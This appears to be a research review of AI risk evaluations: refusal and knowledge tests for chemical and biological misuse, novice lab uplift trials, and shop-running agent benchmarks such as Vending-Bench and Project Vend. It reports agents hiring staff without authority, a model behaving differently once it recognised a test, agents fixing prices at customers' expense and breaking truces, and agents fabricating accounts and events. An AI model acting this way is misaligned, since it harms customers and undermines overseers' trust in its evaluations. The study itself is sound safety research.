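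- If it has dangerous abilities and answers, the company shouldn't release it in any form until the safeguards are better.

Either test alone would fail to distinguish two of these cases. Running both tests also helps in practice, because if a model refuses half the questions in an ability test, its score shows how well the safeguards work rather than what the model could do without them. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that OpenAI dealt with this by training a special version of GPT-4o to answer risky biology questions directly.

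At the start of 2025, few companies reported results both with and without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so in detail for o1. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without defining the term, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards on. Meta had published one sentence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Llama 3.1, saying that it had not detected a meaningful uplift. It did not say whether the safeguards had been on or off.

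The researchers tested four models from 2024 on chemistry to show what the combination adds. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that models rarely refuse them. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, closer to what someone with bad intentions might ask, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
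|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 looks as risky as GPT-4o when judged by knowledge alone, but no riskier than Gemini when judged by refusals alone. Together, the two columns show that GPT-4o most needed better safeguards. GPT-4o's 50% is based on only 39 requests, so its margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, but it is still well above the other models' figures.

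Whether a model is fit for release depends on the limits chosen. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) uses limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and calls them arbitrary. It suggests that all four models might be fit for release with a knowledge limit of 80%, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with public weights. A multiple-choice score of 55% or 45% is weak support for making a model's weights public, which nobody can reverse.

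Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal results are useful even if a model truly cannot help, because they show whether the safeguards will be ready when a later model can. They are answering the objection that a company needs only one good argument for safety, and that the model's inability to help is enough. They concede that a version without refusals is itself a security risk, since someone could steal it, and say that the company must keep it under strict control.

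*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a test in which an outside firm gave the model 120 biology prompts and three experts independently scored each reply. The model refused or partly deflected about a third of the prompts and answered 78 directly. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. The firm concluded that the model's ability was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing Amazon's critical threshold.

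The experts had marked 44 of those 78 prompts as ones the model should definitely refuse, which is 61% of all the prompts they marked that way. That puts Nova Premier in the second of the four cases above, where the risk is limited mainly by the model's lack of ability and the safeguards are not ready for a stronger model. The firm called its analysis exploratory and limited, and a good accuracy score on single prompts does not show how far the model could take someone through a whole project.

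### Chemistry

Developers often use WMDP-Chem, the chemistry part of WMDP, because they have few other tests of chemical risk. It is the only chemistry test that Reflection describes in its chemical weapons assessment. Meta lists a range of public and private tests under "Chemical & Biological", but WMDP-Chem is the only one about chemistry. Bengio and colleagues find that evaluations in general have focused less on chemical risks than on biological ones.

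Companies with limited time probably test biology first because a disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed to it. The legal obstacles don't explain the difference, since they apply to both fields. Testing biology first may be sensible, but a verdict on "chemical and biological" risk can then be mostly about biology, and readers may not notice.

The full set has 408 questions, each with four options, one of them correct. Specialists wrote them to cover knowledge related to chemical weapons, leaving out anything too sensitive to publish. The model chooses an answer rather than having to come up with one, and guessing scores 25% on average.

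If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, its true knowledge k can be worked out from its score s:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

Beam's score of 62.4% then means it knew about 50% of the answers. GLM-5.3 scored 78.2%, the highest of the models Reflection tested, which means it knew about 71%. These estimates are rough and probably a little high, because real models can often eliminate one or two options.

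The way Reflection ran the test may also have lowered the scores. Instead of having the model write an answer, the software picked whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability of coming next. This is the benchmark's standard method and treats every model alike, but it prevents a reasoning model from working through the problem before answering. Someone using Beam at home could let it do so. The score is therefore weak evidence for Reflection's claim that Beam has limited capability.

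A score of 78% on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that a model could guide anyone through practical chemistry. That work takes materials, equipment, many steps in which mistakes accumulate, and the judgment to notice when something has gone wrong. The test measures none of this. Reflection makes this point and interprets the result alongside its tests of refusals.

A better test would be an uplift trial using a harmless synthesis of similar difficulty. Until developers have run enough of these trials, claims that a model poses low chemical risk rest mostly on comparisons with other models and on the difficulty of chemistry.

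### How much a developer should publish

The critics' main complaint about the 2025 cards was that readers couldn't follow the reasoning. STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed that August, is meant to fix this. They consulted 23 experts in government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria for reporting on question sets in chemistry and biology, such as how many questions there were, how the evaluators elicited the answers, how human experts scored, and what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

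Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write the standard, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question set, they counted how many of the relevant criteria the report met at least in part. Each report's best result was 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three reports came out before the standard did, and the researchers picked them because they were among the most detailed available.

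Much of the missing information would be easy to add. Google gave margins of error for its virology scores but not the experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but not the margins of error. None of the three companies printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The last omission is the most serious, because a company that hasn't specified such a result can call its model safe after almost any score.

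McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the STREAM standard while describing badly flawed tests, as long as it gives readers enough information to see the flaws. Even a perfect STREAM score would therefore not mean that the tests were good or that the model is safe.

Companies have good reasons to keep some test details secret. A detailed account of which questions a model answered well could guide someone who wants to do harm. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Bengio and colleagues note that some results stay secret because they are sensitive. But secrecy also protects companies whose tests were poor, and outsiders can't tell when that is the case.

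McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the company leave the sensitive details out of its report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. A company that does this loses no marks for the omission. This is probably the best compromise available, but it only works if the outside body has the time and expertise to check the details.

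A company can publish sample questions with the dangerous parts blacked out. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from the description whether the questions tested recall of facts or planning and reasoning. One sample question with the pathogen's name removed would have shown which.

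## Trials that measure whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Question sets can't measure how much a model helps a person, so some researchers have run uplift trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 novices in Cambridge, Massachusetts, spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting harmless tasks that call for some of the skills needed to make a virus from scratch. Models had recently started to beat virologists at written questions, but one of the trial's researchers explains in a post for METR (2026) that it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

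### How the trial worked

Researchers start an uplift trial by recruiting people like the ones they are worried about. Hong and colleagues wanted novices, so they accepted only adults with at most two weeks of practical experience in the main kinds of work involved. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological science.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use AI models and 76 to a group that could not. If people had chosen their own group, more able people might have preferred one, and their ability would have looked like an effect of the models. Both groups could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but couldn't ask anyone for help. The model group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start and GPT-5 from August. The models ran without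 their usual safety filters.

Hong and colleagues set five tasks as safe stand-ins for weapons work: measuring out small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence. The materials for the tasks were unrelated, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked in 39 four-hour sessions.

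The last step is to compare how many people in each group succeeded. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for the virus task after the sessions had ended, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one, but they did so before learning who had been in which group.

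### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people in the model group completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The results for single tasks look slightly better for the models. (Hong and colleagues give the differences and ratios between the groups, and most of the rates below follow from those.)

| Task | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
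| Measuring out liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 0.29 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. None of the values in the table is below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

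Growing cells was the task that came closest to showing a benefit from the models. The model group also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. Four independent tests of a tool with no effect would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

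Participants had to succeed at the cell task before they could try to produce the virus, which partly explains the model group's advantage in producing it. Among those who succeeded at the cell task, 26% of the model group and 21% of the internet group went on to produce the virus.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into smaller steps and found the model group ahead at 21 of 22. Anyone who completed a late step had also completed the earlier ones, so these results are not 21 independent confirmations. Still, the models seem to have helped people get started and get further. The trial team's own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

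Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from mild assumptions about what effects are plausible and updates them with the data. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that novices would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind with a language model's help (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). So if 10 in 100 novices would succeed with only the internet, about 14 would succeed with language models, though the data are compatible with anything from 7 to 26. They put the probability that language models help at all at 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned comparison because they chose it after seeing the completion numbers.

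### Which effects the trial rules out

The model group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's. How far chance could have moved that figure depends on its standard error. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people with success rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With 4 successes out of 77 and 5 out of 76, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from −8.8 to +6.1 points. This formula is rough when so few people succeed. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers, which gives −9.9 to +6.9.

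Very large effects are therefore unlikely. The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that models would raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, an increase of almost 22 percentage points. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted an increase of 15 points, from 12% to 27%. Both increases are far above the upper end of the interval. But the result doesn't rule out an increase of six points, which would have nearly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to almost 13%.

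A trial's statistical power is its chance of producing a significant result when an effect of a given size is real. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people for 90% power under their original assumptions. But the tasks proved much harder than they expected, and the power fell sharply because so few people in either group succeeded. They calculated afterwards what the power would have been if models had doubled or tripled the odds of finishing (the number of people who finish for each one who doesn't).

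| Situation | Internet only | With models | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Actual internet rate, odds doubled | 6.6% | 12.3% | 36% |
| Actual internet rate, odds tripled | 6.6% | 17.4% | 73% |

The trial was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the completion rate. Five people in the internet group finished, so at least 13 in the model group would have had to finish for the researchers' test to give a significant result. If models truly doubled the completion rate, about ten would finish on average. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

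Recruiting more people is one remedy, and Hong and colleagues suggest others: larger pilot studies to find out how hard the tasks are, and more time for participants. Scoring partial progress would also help, because researchers learn little from a trial that records all 144 people simply as failures.

### Trials of plans and computer work

Most earlier trials assessed only written plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant improvement in accuracy over the internet alone, and an exercise by the research institute RAND, which found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. The RAND exercise had only 15 teams, so it could have missed a substantial effect. Its models dated from the summer of 2023, and these studies are now mainly of historical interest.

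Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 gave a more worrying result. Participants with the model scored 2.53 times as high on written plans as those without it, according to a summary of earlier studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The higher scores don't mean that people with the model would have been 2.53 times as likely to make anything.

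The effect was larger still in a 2026 study of novices doing biology on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Interpreting this ratio requires the underlying rates, because improvements from 5% to 21% and from 20% to 83% would both be roughly fourfold, but one could rely on the novice's answer only in the second case.

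According to the review, the contrast with Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, but the two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, which could explain some of the contrast.

### Why help on paper may not carry over to the bench

A model can often supply the answer to a computer task, but in a laboratory the novice still has to carry out the procedure and notice when something has gone wrong.

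In an invented example, 20% of novices can find a workable plan with the internet and 80% can with a model, and one in ten of those with a workable plan carries it out. Success in the laboratory is then 2% with the internet and 8% with a model. That is a fourfold increase, but the difference is only 6 percentage points, compared with 60 at the planning stage, and a trial of 153 people would usually fail to detect it. The increase would be smaller than fourfold if the people who needed a model to write their plan were also the least able to follow it.

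Tacit knowledge is practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may teach such skills better than text, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants in the model group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but those who used models most were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

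On the DNA task, the models also often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones. An expert might have caught these mistakes, but most novices couldn't, much like the patients in the Oxford trial who had trouble telling a chatbot's correct suggestions from its wrong ones.

A later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding novices back. This matters for forecasting because developers reduce such errors with every new model, usually without considering weapons. If novices had lacked only manual skills, better models would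 change little until people could learn those skills from them.

### Amazon's threshold exceedance framework

In July 2026 Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, published a "threshold exceedance framework", a set of rules for deciding beforehand how much uplift is too much. The framework sets out who may take part, what the plans must cover and which results count as crossing a limit. The team applied it to a model before the model's release.

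The researchers report 527 participants, though the group sizes they list add up to 531. In three of the four fields, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. They wrote attack plans for scenarios the researchers set, and nobody carried out any part of the plans. Some participants had only a search engine, and others had the model from the start. Another group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with the model on the second.

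This design separates two kinds of help. Generative uplift is how much better people's plans are when they write them with the model from the beginning than when they use only a search engine. Revisionist uplift is how much people improve an existing plan by revising it with the model. Someone who doesn't know where to start might need the first kind of help, while someone with a flawed plan might gain more from the second. In at least one field, the two measures changed significantly in opposite directions, so a trial of only one would have been misleading.

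Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Gupta and colleagues called an uplift "material" only if a score rose by at least 10% of its scale (ten points on a scale from 0 to 100) and the rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for making a plan and for improving one.

| Field | Material uplift | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Experts' estimate that a plan would lead to delivery of a weapon |
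|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The model gave expert-quality instruction in more than 10% of plans in every field, which exceeded the framework's limit. But Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in only one field, so expert-level answers were a poor guide to uplift. The chemical plans had the highest share of expert-level instruction, yet their technical quality did not improve.

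The estimates in the last column are the experts' opinions, and nobody can test them. For each field, the researchers compared the lowest of the experts' average ratings with a limit based on how often real attempts had succeeded.

Requiring both kinds of uplift makes false alarms less likely, but it could also hide a real danger, because an attacker who already has a plan needs help only with improving it. In the chemical field, revising the plans with the model improved their operational side, such as avoiding detection, but this didn't count as material uplift. A more cautious developer would investigate even if only one kind appeared.

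Some of the improvement measured as revisionist uplift may have come from extra time. People had a second day to work on their plans as well as access to the model, and no group revised for a second day with only a search engine. A control group that did so would solve this problem, but it would require more participants and more expert scoring.

Gupta and colleagues report that the developers responded to the radiological result by training the model on examples of the problem and updating its content filters before a broader release. In a repeat of the test, the scores no longer crossed the limits. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked under the conditions of the trial, but the model may still contain the underlying knowledge, which someone who got around the safeguards could use.

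The choice of participants also limits what a trial can show. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify the kind of attacker they have in mind before they test, including their knowledge, money, organisation and time. A trial of people with one college course provides little evidence about a well-funded group with a trained biologist. Zhang notes that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help state weapons programmes with moderate resources, a question that no trial of novices could settle.

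### What the 2025 trial means for current models

The laboratory trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Participants were paid and had free use of a well-equipped laboratory and models without safety filters, yet 94% of them did not complete the core sequence. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold effect is well outside the intervals from the 2025 trial.

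The trial does not show that AI gives novices no help. It had too little statistical power to rule out a doubling, and the results for individual tasks lean towards a modest benefit. Low power is not evidence of a large hidden effect either, though some critics of the result seem to assume it is. The trial also provides little evidence about people with more training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

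The age of the models is a bigger problem for anyone using the trial today. The last session was in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By November 2026 the results were 15 months old, and developers had replaced every model that the participants started with. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

Newer models seem to give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues show that a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to assemble them, while a 2026 model got both right. In the trial, fewer than one in five people completed the DNA task, and it was the only one of the five tasks on which the model group did worse. If better advice helped more people complete it, noticeably more could complete the whole core sequence. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab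 science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw laboratory data, another skill novices lack. It reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and describes where models still fall short. Neither Rodriguez and colleagues nor OpenAI measured whether novices now succeed more often.

No completed laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by mid-November 2026. The closest is a small planning trial for Beam, in which novices wrote plans relating to a known biological threat with either Beam or Kimi K3, another downloadable model. Beam gave less help on the scoring rubric, but Reflection says the result was not statistically significant. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing two models also can't show whether both are far more useful than a search engine. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable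 models.

Current models probably help novices in the laboratory more than the 2025 models did, but nobody has measured how much more. A developer that waits for a definitive trial of each model will always be deciding with results from an older one. It could get an earlier warning by giving each new model the questions that novices asked in 2025 and having experts check the advice, although the novices' later questions depended on the older models' replies. It could also keep a laboratory, a set of tasks and trained staff ready between releases, so that a new trial could start in weeks rather than months. Each trial would need a new internet-only group, because what people can find online changes too. Hong and colleagues already had to block the AI summaries that search engines show above their results.

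## AI agents running a shop: small errors that end in business failure

An AI agent running a business can act on a mistake for weeks before anyone notices, whereas a novice who gets bad laboratory advice usually finds out when the cells don't grow.

### A simulated vending machine

A language model can easily write to a supplier, set a price or restock a machine once. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could keep doing these tasks for months. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that evaluates AI agents.

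The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate its machine. It can search the web, send emails, check its storeroom and bank balance, take notes and skip to the next day. A second AI program does the physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. To buy stock, the agent has to find a wholesaler, ask what it sells, and email an order with a delivery address and an account to charge. GPT-4o writes the wholesaler's replies, using real information about the company. The goods arrive a few days later.

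The simulation calculates sales from each product's reference price, usual number of sales a day and price elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. In an invented example, a drink costs the agent $1, sells ten units a day at its reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 20% to $2.40 cuts sales by 30%, to seven a day, and daily profit falls from $10 to $9.80. The simulation also adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and range of products.

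A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts its cash, any cash still in the machine, and its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Average day on which sales stopped |
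|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67, when the run ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 65 |

Sonnet's average was more than twice the human's score, but only three of its five runs made any money. Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 only because of one good run, and its other four failed within days without selling anything. The human player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, which is plausible, but the only evidence is that player's opinion.

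The score is also a poor measure of how badly a run failed. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, yet its lowest score was higher than GPT-4o's average. An agent that gives up early keeps most of its $500, so it can finish ahead of one that keeps trading badly.

### From a late delivery to collapse

The models usually failed in the same way. The agent ordered goods and got an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived, though they might not come until later in the day, and told the second program to fill the machine. The program reported an error because the goods weren't in the storeroom. A person would have waited or checked again, but the agents looked for a fault to fix, and few of them got back to selling drinks.

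In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent wrote to a support team that did not exist and then declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, so the agent reported a cybercrime to the FBI. When prompted to continue, it replied that the business was dead, although it still had $476.

After the same misreading, o3-mini started typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom only once, before the goods arrived. It then sent the supplier daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover when the agent noticed the date on an old delivery email, more than 800 messages after it had declared the business a failure.

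The failures do not seem to come from the agents' memory filling up. The agents could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (fragments of words) of their own history, plus anything they looked up in their notes. If filling this memory caused the failures, sales should have stopped at around the same time. But Sonnet's memory filled on day 51, on average, and its sales continued until day 102. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, before its memory filled on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the day memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Agents built on GPT-4o mini also did worse with more memory.

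Backlund and Petersson conclude that a growing input cannot explain the failures on its own. The data would not support a much stronger claim, because with nine pairs of averages even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant. Memory may well matter for some later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did better in a newer version of the test when it reasoned less. At its highest reasoning setting, it condensed its history more than twice as often, and Andon Labs suspects that it lost useful information each time.

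### A year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version that lasts a simulated year and includes more of the problems the company had met when running real machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch to a worse deal after offering a better one, and even honest ones haggle. Deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

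The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year, and is told this in its instructions. This closes a loophole in the first version, where Sonnet's highest-scoring run piled up stock in the storeroom and kept ordering more.

Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals early in 2026 with just over $8,000. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that by late September GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and the much cheaper GPT-6 Sol $14,428. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. Astra earns about a quarter of that, though an ordinary shopkeeper might also earn far less than the estimate.

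A newer model can also do worse. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, published by the Chinese outlet 新智元 in November 2026, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth. According to Andon Labs, the model knew it was in a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, including the price elasticities. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small for wholesale prices. The suspicions may or may not have caused the low score, but how a model treats customers it believes are fake is a poor guide to how it would treat real ones.

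### How small errors add up

The formula for a run of clean tests also applies to an agent's steps. If the agent makes a serious error on 0.1% of steps, and any such error ruins the business, its chance of success over 2,000 steps is (1 − 0.001)^2,000, or about 13.5%. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate drops to 0.01% and the chance of success rises to about 82%. Repair is even more important in Vending-Bench 2, where a year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

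| Errors repaired | Success over 50 steps | Over 2,000 steps | Over 6,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 81.9% | 54.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.2% |

A test of 50 steps can hardly tell these agents apart, although the worst of them would almost never survive a year.

Developers could, however, test error recovery without simulating a whole year. They could plant a fault in the middle of a task, such as a late delivery or a wrong balance, and count how often the agent recovers. In the first Vending-Bench, the runs failed because the agents couldn't get past a trivial delivery mistake. A test of a few dozen steps would probably have exposed this weakness.

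Detecting rare collapses still takes many long runs. If five runs all go well, the true collapse rate could be as high as 45%, by the same reasoning as for single conversations. To support a claim that at most one run in 20 collapses, a developer needs 59 runs without a collapse. Andon Labs puts the fees for one simulated year at $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so 59 runs would cost about $6,100 or $48,000, either of which OpenAI could easily afford.

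The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in a shop they usually aren't. *MerchantBench*, a simulation of online selling, is designed so that each action limits later choices and feedback arrives after varying delays. If an agent wrongly concludes that its supplier has cheated it, that mistake will lead to a string of other bad decisions.

This clustering concentrates errors in fewer runs. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent makes two errors on average in 2,000 steps. If errors always came in bursts of 20, only about one run in ten would contain any, but the business in that run would be very hard to save. A developer that tried five runs would have about a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

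An agent that checks its work while still holding the mistaken belief that caused an error may confirm the error instead of fixing it, so one cannot assume that it will catch 90% of its errors every time. Dishonest suppliers make this worse because they keep exploiting the agent's weaknesses.

Errors also differ in size. A shop can survive pricing many drinks badly, but in one year-long run Opus 4.8 sent a supplier more than $9,000 for a fraudulent "membership". That is more than Opus 4.6 typically had in the bank at the end of a year.

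### Claude's office shop

The first Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula, so they couldn't talk the agent into a discount as real customers could. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. People from Andon Labs did the physical work and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

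The shop lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and even free goods. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. It was offering them again within days. The steepest loss came during a craze for tungsten cubes, which Claudius bought in quantity and sold below cost.

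At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this. Nobody would have written a test for it, which is a good reason to watch an agent run a small real business before giving it a larger one.

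Anthropic and Andon Labs then changed the shop as well as the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the agent, Claudius, could always see what it had paid for each item. Claudius also got customer records, a web browser, reminders and a way to take payment before placing an order. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius check the price and delivery time before answering a customer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

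A second agent, Seymour Cash, became Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour's management. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, so having one check the other was a much weaker safeguard than it looked.

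The agents were still easy to manipulate. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. Claudius had no authority to employ people, but it tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Another employee convinced it, with no evidence, that a large group had voted on a name for the manager. Claudius then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive.

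Anthropic's employees eventually got bored with tricking the AI agent running the shop, so the company let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try. The reporters talked the agent into giving its stock away, and it bought a PlayStation, wine and a live fish. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

Despite the newsroom result, Claudius had become much better at dealing with customers who acted in good faith, and they may be most of an office snack shop's customers. It was still bad at dealing with people who set out to exploit it. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven real machines, all in the offices of AI companies or closely related businesses. Customers there probably try harder than most to trick an agent, but they have less reason than a thief to keep a successful trick secret.

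### Why profit is a poor measure of safety

An agent can also make money by cheating people. Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at one location, each with its own machine, and lets them email and trade with each other. In a July 2026 game, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others agreed, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The agreement would have guaranteed the sellers at least 65 cents a bottle at the customers' expense, and the score does not include that cost to customers.

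TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won that round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model once noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards a similar deal. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol.

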